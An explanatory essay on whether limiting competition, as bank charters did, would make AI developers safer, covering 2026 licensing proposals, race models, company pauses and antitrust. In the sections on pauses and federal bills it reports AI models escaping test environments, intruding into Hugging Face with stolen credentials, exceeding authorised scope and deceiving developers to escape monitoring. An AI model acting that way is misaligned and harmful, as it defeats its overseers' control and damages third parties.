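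Keeley used data on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. He measured charter value as the ratio of the market value of a company's assets to their value in its accounts, since investors pay extra for a company that they expect to earn rents. *Sources of Bank Charter Values* reports that this ratio fell sharply in the 1970s. Keeley found that companies with higher ratios held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that these depositors considered them safer. But the ratio is an imperfect measure of protection from competition, because it also falls when investors realise that a bank has made bad loans, and such a bank is risky whether or not it has new rivals.

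The most expensive failures of the period, those of thrifts, did not start with competition either. Thrifts took savings and mainly lent for homes, and they had their own federal insurer. *The Thrift Insurance Crisis* (1989), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco newsletter, cites Treasury estimates that by March 1989 this insurer was insolvent by about $90 billion. It identifies the rise in interest rates from late 1979 through 1981 as the catalyst. Thrifts had made long loans at fixed rates and suddenly had to pay much more for deposits. Charter value may help explain why some thrifts then gambled, but it doesn't explain their original losses.

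*Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) uses a better method to isolate the effect of competition. For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. Between 1982 and 1995 they opened their borders at different times and to different neighbours. Banks tend to expand near their headquarters, so when California admitted banks from Arizona, banks in southern California faced more new competition than those in the north. Jiang and colleagues could therefore compare banks within the same state and year, which rules out explanations such as a local recession.

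Their sample covers 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. They measured risk mainly by how much a company's share price moved from day to day. They calculated that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition increased this risk by 48%, but because they measured risk in logarithms, their coefficient implies an increase of about 62%. Competition also lowered profits and charter values, as Keeley's explanation predicts, and led banks to lend more to new customers, whom they knew less well.

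This is good evidence that losing protection made banks riskier investments, but it concerns share price volatility rather than bank failures. Other researchers found that banks lost less on bad loans after states relaxed their rules. The result also depends on the detailed measure of competition. Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect when they used a simpler measure, whether a state had opened its border to any other state.

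### How market power can make loans riskier

A bank with few competitors can charge borrowers more, which can change what they do. Suppose a business borrows 100 and can choose between a safe project that returns 120 and a risky one that returns 130 half the time and nothing otherwise. If the risky project fails, the business goes bankrupt and repays nothing.

| Amount to repay | Expected profit from safe project | Expected profit from risky project |
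|---|---|---|
| 105 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 115 | 5 | 7.5 |

The business chooses the safe project when credit is cheap and the risky one when it is expensive. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argued that such effects can make banks riskier as their markets become more concentrated. They described the earlier evidence that competition causes risk as mixed.

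A follow-up paper, *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal, 2005), supported them with data on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and on banks in 134 non-industrialised countries from 1993 to 2004. It found that banks in more concentrated markets earned higher profits but were also more likely to fail. *Loan Market Competition and Bank Risk-Taking* replies that banks can choose different borrowers. Competition also reduces the value of banks' charters, so if cheaper credit makes their existing borrowers safer, banks may switch to riskier ones and more than cancel the improvement.

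The studies also measure different things, with Boyd and his co-authors looking at how few banks a market has and Jiang and colleagues at how easily new ones can enter. Banking can become more concentrated even as entry gets easier, as earlier research found when barriers between states were removed. The study by Jiang and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of a licence that restricts entry. But they also cite a comparison of countries that linked stronger barriers to entry with more banking crises, although such comparisons cannot easily establish the cause.

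Boyd and de Nicoló's argument could also apply to AI. A hospital that pays a dominant developer more for its model has less money for staff to check the model's recommendations.

### Whether the regulator would withdraw the licence

A valuable charter does not deter an owner from gambling if the owner expects to keep it after a failure. In the example with a charter worth 80, the owner will gamble if q, the chance of losing the charter after a failure, is below 62.5%.

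Regulators in the 1980s often let insolvent institutions stay open. Shareholders of an insolvent bank have little left to lose. Bennett, an economist writing in the San Francisco Fed's *Economic Review*, argued that the delay in closing such institutions added a sizeable subsidy to risk-taking. A 1989 law gave regulators more power to close insolvent thrifts promptly, as the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *FIRREA and Deposit Insurance Reform* (1989) explains. A 1991 law then required them to intervene earlier as a bank's capital fell.

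The 1991 law left an exception for banks whose failure would seriously damage the economy. The government can protect even uninsured creditors of such a bank if the Treasury secretary and two-thirds majorities at two other agencies agree. Creditors seem to have expected this protection. *Deposit Rate Advantages at the Largest Banks* (Jacewitz and Pogach, 2011) reports that between 2007 and 2008 the largest banks paid a risk premium on deposits 0.39 percentage points lower than other banks did, after adjusting for common measures of risk. On $10 billion of deposits, that saves $39 million a year. A bailout that protects creditors but wipes out shareholders leaves shareholders with a reason to be careful, though it gives creditors less reason to monitor them. If the bailout also lets shareholders keep the bank, they have less reason to be careful too.

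Direct supervision may restrain risk-taking much as a valuable charter does. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, studied American banks from 1986 to 2003 and found that charter value restrained risk less in the later years, even though charters had become more valuable. They attributed this to higher capital, stricter supervision and more alert investors. Their data end before the 2008 crisis, when the government had to rescue some of the largest banks despite all three restraints.

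Governments may find it equally hard to shut down an AI developer on which hospitals and public agencies depend, though they will sometimes act against a single model. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that models from the frontier developer Anthropic were offline in June 2026 after the US government cited a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in the company's Fable 5 model. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The interruption was easier to tolerate because customers could turn to other developers in the meantime.

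Limiting the number of AI developers would therefore make each licence more valuable, which discourages risk-taking, but would also make the regulator less willing to withdraw one. Suppose that with five licensed developers, each licence is worth 80 and the regulator would withdraw one after 90% of serious failures. At a 20% chance of serious failure, the expected loss is 14.4, enough to deter a gamble worth 10. A sole developer's licence might be worth 200, but if the regulator would withdraw it after only 20% of serious failures, the expected loss falls to 8, which is too little to deter the same gamble.

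### Licences for models and licences for firms

Proposals to license AI differ in what the government would approve and in whether it would limit the number of approvals. Older industries provide examples of each combination:

| What the government approves | Open to everyone who qualifies | Limited in number |
|---|---|---|
| A product | A new aircraft design | A new drug with a period of exclusive sale |
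| A firm | An American airline after 1978 | An American trucking company before 1980 |

Only a limit on the number of licensed firms creates a lasting economic rent by itself, but a slow or expensive safety test can still protect firms that have already passed. If testing costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million.

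The threat of losing approval for one model is also weaker than the threat of losing a licence for the whole firm, because models soon become outdated. Suppose a developer earns a rent of $1 billion a year but must replace its model every six months. Approval for one model is worth about $500 million, while a permanent licence for the firm is worth $10 billion at a discount rate of 10%. If skipping some safety work saves $200 million and carries a 20% chance of losing approval, the expected loss is $100 million for the model but $2 billion for the firm, so only the threat to the firm's licence would deter the developer. But the regulator would be more reluctant to withdraw the firm's licence, because that would cut off every customer at once.

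Even a developer that earns no rent has something to lose, because it must pay to train a model before selling it. If a regulator blocks a model that cost $1 billion to train, the developer can't recover that money from customers. Nuclear plants in competitive markets have a similar motive to comply, since they lose revenue whenever the safety regulator keeps them closed.

### Amodei's proposal of June 2026

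In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding safety rules modelled on those of agencies such as the FAA, the aviation safety regulator. A qualified third party would have to test models trained with more than a set amount of computing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a model's release if it found the risk unacceptable. Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

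The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, an approach known as regulatory markets. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may soon need stricter rules.

He had previously supported laws that required only disclosure, because he feared that rules written too early would miss the real dangers. He says that when a company has to meet a fixed list of requirements, such as those in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, 95% of its compliance effort could easily go to the ones that matter little. He changed his view after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model convinced him that cybersecurity risks had become real.

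Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed *Advanced AI Framework* alongside the essay. It is looser than the comparison with aircraft suggests, because developers could release models without permission, whereas a new airliner design needs FAA approval before it can carry passengers. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would see the full report, test the most capable models and publish a review. An agency could act against a developer that skipped these steps, or whose models still posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The framework suggests licensing evaluators, but it would not license developers or limit their number.

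One of the framework's possible penalties is a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation. Existing customers would keep a working service, but the developer could not release its next model, so a regulator might be more willing to use this penalty than a complete shutdown. To prevent abuse, the framework includes options such as requiring the agency to go to court and limiting penalties to violations listed in the law. Such limits make the agency more accountable, but they would also delay its response and could leave it powerless against a danger the law did not list.

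The proposal also addresses only part of human oversight. Tests for loss of control could show whether people can monitor and stop a model, but the proposal would not require an insurer that buys the model to keep its human reviewers.

### Would testing entrench the largest developers?

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The following month, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) made that accusation. Its author, the regulatory adviser Eric Miller, argues that only rich companies, not a ten-person start-up, could afford independent testing and compliance with complex rules. He compares the proposal to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for cheaper generics. He also expects it to suppress open models, which developers publish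 for others to run and modify, and push their users towards companies like Anthropic.

Miller gives no estimate of the costs, and the framework would exempt his ten-person start-up because it covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such thresholds spare small competitors the fixed cost of testing.

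They also leave a gap, because a new company that spent $800 million a year on research and had no sales would be exempt, however dangerous its model. If training gets cheaper, more dangerous models will come from companies this small, and some could undercut developers that pay for testing. Anthropic acknowledges that the amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense. But a developer has to test its model to learn what it can do, so a capability threshold would bring back some of the cost for small companies.

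Miller's objection is stronger for open models. Once a developer has published a model, other people hold copies that no regulator can reliably recall. A government trying to prevent a catastrophe would therefore have to be stricter before releasing an open model than a closed one. Blocking a large developer's open model would also hurt the small companies that had planned to build on it, even though they were exempt from testing themselves.

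Letting private evaluators compete might make testing cheaper and prevent a single official from deciding who can enter the market. But developers would prefer the most lenient evaluator. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before 2008, when the banks that created mortgage securities paid for the ratings and many top-rated securities later failed. Anthropic's framework proposes that the government rate evaluators on their rigour and assign highly rated ones to developers at random. Developers could pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depended on a single client.

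Anthropic admits that few organisations can do this work yet. OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised it for setting out the override of state law in far more detail than its threshold definitions, its measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. Until there are more evaluators, a mandatory test could become a bottleneck, and the developers tested first would earn extra profits while their competitors waited.

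The charter-value argument makes the capture objection harder to resolve, because the rent that critics want to prevent also gives a bank's owner a reason to be careful. An open test with exemptions for small firms does less to entrench the leading developers, but it also gives them less to lose, so it must rely more on competent evaluators and a regulator willing to block a model. If those institutions can be built, the open test looks better for oversight, since a rent gives developers a reason to avoid only the failures that would lose them their licence.

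### State laws on frontier AI

American states have not gone as far as Amodei proposes. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which he describes as transparency legislation. None requires a developer to obtain a government licence before releasing a model, so developers have no equivalent of a bank charter to lose.

Illinois applies its law to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's main duties apply only to developers that exceed the same revenue figure and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the computing threshold in Anthropic's framework. Those developers must publish and follow a safety framework. When Anthropic endorsed the California bill, it called the bill's computing threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. California's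 maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, which is a much weaker deterrent than the loss of a valuable charter.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research centre CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed, while more modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law. This pattern fits the capture objection, because rules that copy what the leading developers already do require little change from them. But such rules could also protect careful developers from being undercut. The pattern alone cannot show which effect is larger.

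Congress may replace these laws. FGS Global reports that a bipartisan draft published on 4 June 2026 would block state AI laws for three years. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Congress not to do this without passing a "rigorous" federal law. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a critical safety incident in almost the same words as Anthropic's framework, and includes a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. California's law had already used that definition, so the similarity doesn't show that Anthropic wrote the bill.

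Another federal bill, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, would give the government access to frontier models for testing but no power to block them. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The National Security Agency would give developers guidance about the threats it found, and they could decide whether to follow it. An existing executive order only invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

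## Whether leading AI developers have used their lead to keep safeguards

Frontier AI developers have no charter to protect them from competition, but a lead over rivals could give them similar protection. A company whose model is six months ahead can test it for three months and still release it first. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all delayed or paused work on their models, citing safety. But they also had recent accidents, government pressure and worried customers, so the delays alone do not show that a lead makes developers more cautious.

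### A race in which safety costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

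Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It holds back as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

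The leader therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or complete safety if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.2, for example, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 when e is 1 and 0.4 when e is 0.5.

In this model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because it would lose everything in a disaster and gains nothing by winning more easily. A company that would bear only part of the harm, or that earns more the further ahead it gets, would use less of its lead for safety.

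The probability of a disaster also depends on the number of teams and what they know about each other. The table shows this probability, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, when μ is 2. At that value, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
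|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

If five teams know nothing about capability, each expects to win only one time in five, so it will seldom suffer from its own carelessness but can still improve its chances by being careless. Information adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. More teams can sometimes lower the risk. When e is 0.5, μ is 5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

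Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would usually reduce the risk of a disaster in their model. But the model does not include any harm from leaving one team in control of a very powerful AI.

### Safety that helps a firm compete

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which safety saves money instead of causing delay. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but if it gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose business or pay a fine. The provider and the agencies can each pay for extra safety training that makes such errors rarer.

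An agency's unit cost is a + b/N^β, where N is the amount of safety training behind its chatbot, b is the cost of errors without that training and β measures how quickly training reduces them. If the provider does little, each agency brings N up to

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of a unit of training and A is the profit the agency loses when its unit cost rises. With m agencies whose services are similar to a degree γ between 0 and 1, A is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times the value that would maximise the profit of the industry as a whole. If there are five agencies, γ is 0.5 and β is 1, each does about 53% more safety training than the industry's joint profit would justify. Part of what a careful agency gains is business taken from other agencies, which adds nothing to their combined profit.

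That is a weaker argument for competition than it seems, because the industry's profit is a low standard. With the same numbers, the agencies do about 3% less training than would be best for the industry and its customers together, and even that measure leaves out the direct harm of accidents to customers. Adding competitors also reduces each agency's training, by about 17% when the number of agencies goes from two to five, because an agency that sells less saves less by avoiding errors.

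The provider, which corresponds to a frontier developer, may underinvest in training. Its training benefits every agency, but it recovers the cost only through the fees it can negotiate. Suppose it charges by subscription and captures half of the gain from its model, and suppose ρ, a measure of how well its general training carries over to the agencies' own tasks, is 0.5. As long as the agencies also pay for training, the provider then does only about a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. A provider with more bargaining power trains more because it keeps more of the benefit. Tsoy therefore offers some support for sheltering a developer from competition, even though the result about the agencies favours competition.

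The two models differ because they concern different safeguards. In the race, a safeguard takes time and prevents a single disaster, so a careful team may lose everything to a faster one. In Tsoy's market, a safeguard prevents small, frequent errors that the firm itself pays for, so careful firms win customers. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes and assumes no firm gains enough from AI to drive the others out, which excludes the drastic cost advantage Arrow described. Real developers face both situations. Competition gives them a good reason to fix a chatbot that misleads customers, but much less reason to spend two months checking whether a model could break out of its test environment.

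### What the developers promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment and to check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. This clause may no longer apply in this form. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry's proposals to slow down, OpenAI published a new safety framework on 18 November 2026 that covers the whole life of its models.

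In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's condition resembles the race model, in which a leader can maintain as much safety as its lead allows. OpenAI's clause depends on what its rivals release, regardless of who is ahead. Both policies allow weaker safeguards when competition is most intense, and both leave much of the judgement to the company, which would benefit from relaxing its safeguards.

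A company that can be cautious only while it leads also has a reason to get ahead and stay there. In September, Anthropic's chief executive warned of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His answer is what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He accepts that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

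In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi objects that Anthropic's strategy pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He also suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even if they are sincere, the mechanism works best for practices that job applicants can see.

### How long a lead lasts

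Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei writes that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and are rarely more than six months to a year ahead of Chinese models.

A six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to build its successors. A company that did this alone would use up half to three-quarters of the same lead on each such model. It could probably do so once without losing its lead, but not with every generation of models.

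A company also cannot count on keeping its lead. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, just as Anthropic was postponing training of its next model. Some researchers think no existing lead is long enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He concludes that doing so probably requires an international agreement. If he is right, protecting one company or even one country from competition would provide too little time to prevent the worst outcomes, though it could still support ordinary testing.

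### Pauses that followed accidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model could carry out cyberattacks. The models broke out of the closed test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. The people running the test at OpenAI, one of the world's leading developers, therefore did not know in time what their models were doing.

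OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the company to pause training and described it as the first he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused again, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

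A comfortable lead does not explain these decisions. OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Fear of another accident is the more likely reason, perhaps along with concern for the company's reputation, since businesses that let OpenAI's agents into their own systems had just seen what they could do to someone else's. OpenAI may also have been acting on its written pledge to stop development at the "critical" threshold in its policy until it had better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the July incident might have crossed that threshold, though OpenAI had not confirmed this.

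At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This case looks more like Tsoy's market than the race. An agent that exceeds its instructions can delete a customer's files or spend the customer's money, so customers have as much reason as the public to want the fault fixed, and OpenAI could have withheld the model for commercial reasons alone.

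Like OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's summer pauses followed accidents. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These measures fit a desire to avoid another accident better than they fit the idea that Anthropic was spending extra profits from weak competition on safety.

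Meta has not led the field, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that it had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned this while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, so the delay also helped his argument against outside limits. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and those profits can cover the cost of a delay whether or not its AI is ahead.

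The US government caused other delays. Nolan reports that its restrictions took Anthropic's models offline in June, and that OpenAI then had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. These delays are weak evidence of what the companies would have done by choice.

### Delays without an accident

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model is the closest example of a developer giving up some of its lead to be cautious. In April 2026 the company revealed that the unreleased model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anyone with access to the model could have used such flaws to attack others. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk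 of a several-month model lead".

If his account is right, Anthropic did what the race model predicts of a leader that fears a disaster. But the size of the sacrifice is his own estimate, published months later. Releasing a tool that could break into so much software would also have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits and government action, so the delay doesn't prove that it would use its lead to guard against a danger nobody could trace back to it.

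Anthropic announced a second voluntary delay on 30 November. It had postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training, which gives a model its basic abilities) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

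Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to working on alignment (making models behave as intended), security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). It had also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Reassigning engineers is more direct evidence of committing resources to oversight than a change of date, since they could otherwise have been building the next model.

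The delay does not fit Anthropic's February policy well. Anthropic had no obvious significant lead, since American developers were only a few months apart and Google was releasing new models. Either it was willing to be careful without a lead, or the delay hurt it less than it appeared to. UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued, which makes up for part of the lost time. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had new products to sell, and postponing a training run mostly threatens future revenue.

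Anthropic could afford six weeks. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But most of that money came from investors who expect to profit from Anthropic's future models, not from economic rent, and they will supply more only while they believe that Anthropic can keep up.

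Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company also decides which research falls under the 14-day rule, because safety work is exempt. Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The best evidence that the delay was real is that Anthropic had already mentioned it in its 26 October filing, where a false statement could bring legal penalties.

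### Pressure from rivals and shareholders

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 of them signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development, and said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

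The statement is weak evidence that a company cannot slow down alone, even though its signatories know the industry well. Asking the government to restrain everyone is much easier for an employee than persuading their own employer to stop. Within about four months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused important work without waiting for their rivals. Competition seems to have done more to shorten these pauses than to discourage them.

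Public shareholders add to the pressure. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion in what The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* calls the biggest initial offering in history. OpenAI has been preparing its own listing. Anthropic had warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also told investors that other developers might not adopt similar measures, in which case its own caution might not prevent harm.

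Falling behind could slow Anthropic's growth and leave it short of cash, because customers pay by usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. By Zvi's count, it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, or about twelve years of sales at its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. He also reads the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The 14-day wait slows that work, which may explain why it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

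Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% during trading on the day it announced the November delay, although they were recovering from a fall the week before, and index funds had to buy the stock that day. A six-week delay may have been too short to worry investors. Zvi writes that the founders hold a special class of shares that lets them largely keep control. Activist shareholders pushed some American railroads to cut staff, but they would find it much harder to put that kind of pressure on Anthropic, so the company's caution depends heavily on what a few founders want.

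OpenAI published a statement a few hours after Anthropic's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they also want shared safety standards, so that progress can continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*). VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day.

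Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. As a first step, the company will publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it considers a promising basis for safety thresholds. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that developers may take more risks if they learn how close their rivals are but agree on nothing else. Publishing the figures would reduce this danger only if every developer also had to meet the same safety requirements once it reached a given level.

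## The 2026 dispute over letting AI developers coordinate a slowdown

A developer that delays a model alone gives its rivals time to catch up, but if all the leading developers delay equally long, each keeps its place. Agreeing to do this is legally risky for the companies under competition law. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a limited exception to that law. Critics replied that he was proposing a cartel, a group of competitors that agree not to compete.

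### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, but he didn't propose that they stop training. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He also thought that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He believed that an extra year or two spent on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger.

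His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. In the second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

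Antitrust law matters mainly for coordination between companies. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the essay, in which Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between developers "or at least" enabled them. Officials would not have to take part in the talks, but the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

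A waiver that lets developers hold conversations would not necessarily cover an agreement they reach in them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, notes that under Amodei's proposal developers might jointly limit their training compute, the kinds of training runs they carry out and their use of AI to improve AI. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Supporters and opponents of "the waiver" therefore often have different requests in mind.

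Amodei preferred regulation to a private agreement because a law also binds companies that refuse to cooperate. But laws take time, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that companies should set standards together in the meantime.

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the essay the same day and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, also endorsed it. He said, however, that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but the developer can still use it to build a more powerful one.

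Four days after the essay, no company had named a model it would delay, as TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out. Vance, the US vice president, said the companies' appeals for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse".

### Why safety is a weak defence in court

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies only to agreements, so a company that decides alone to delay a model doesn't break it, even if it hopes others will follow.

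Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Restricting output is included because a shortage raises prices, as price-fixing does. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

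A court might still choose the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied that rule to a limit on televised college football games, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules. The Court still struck the limit down. Developers would find it harder to argue that their product depends on cooperation, since each already sells models on its own.

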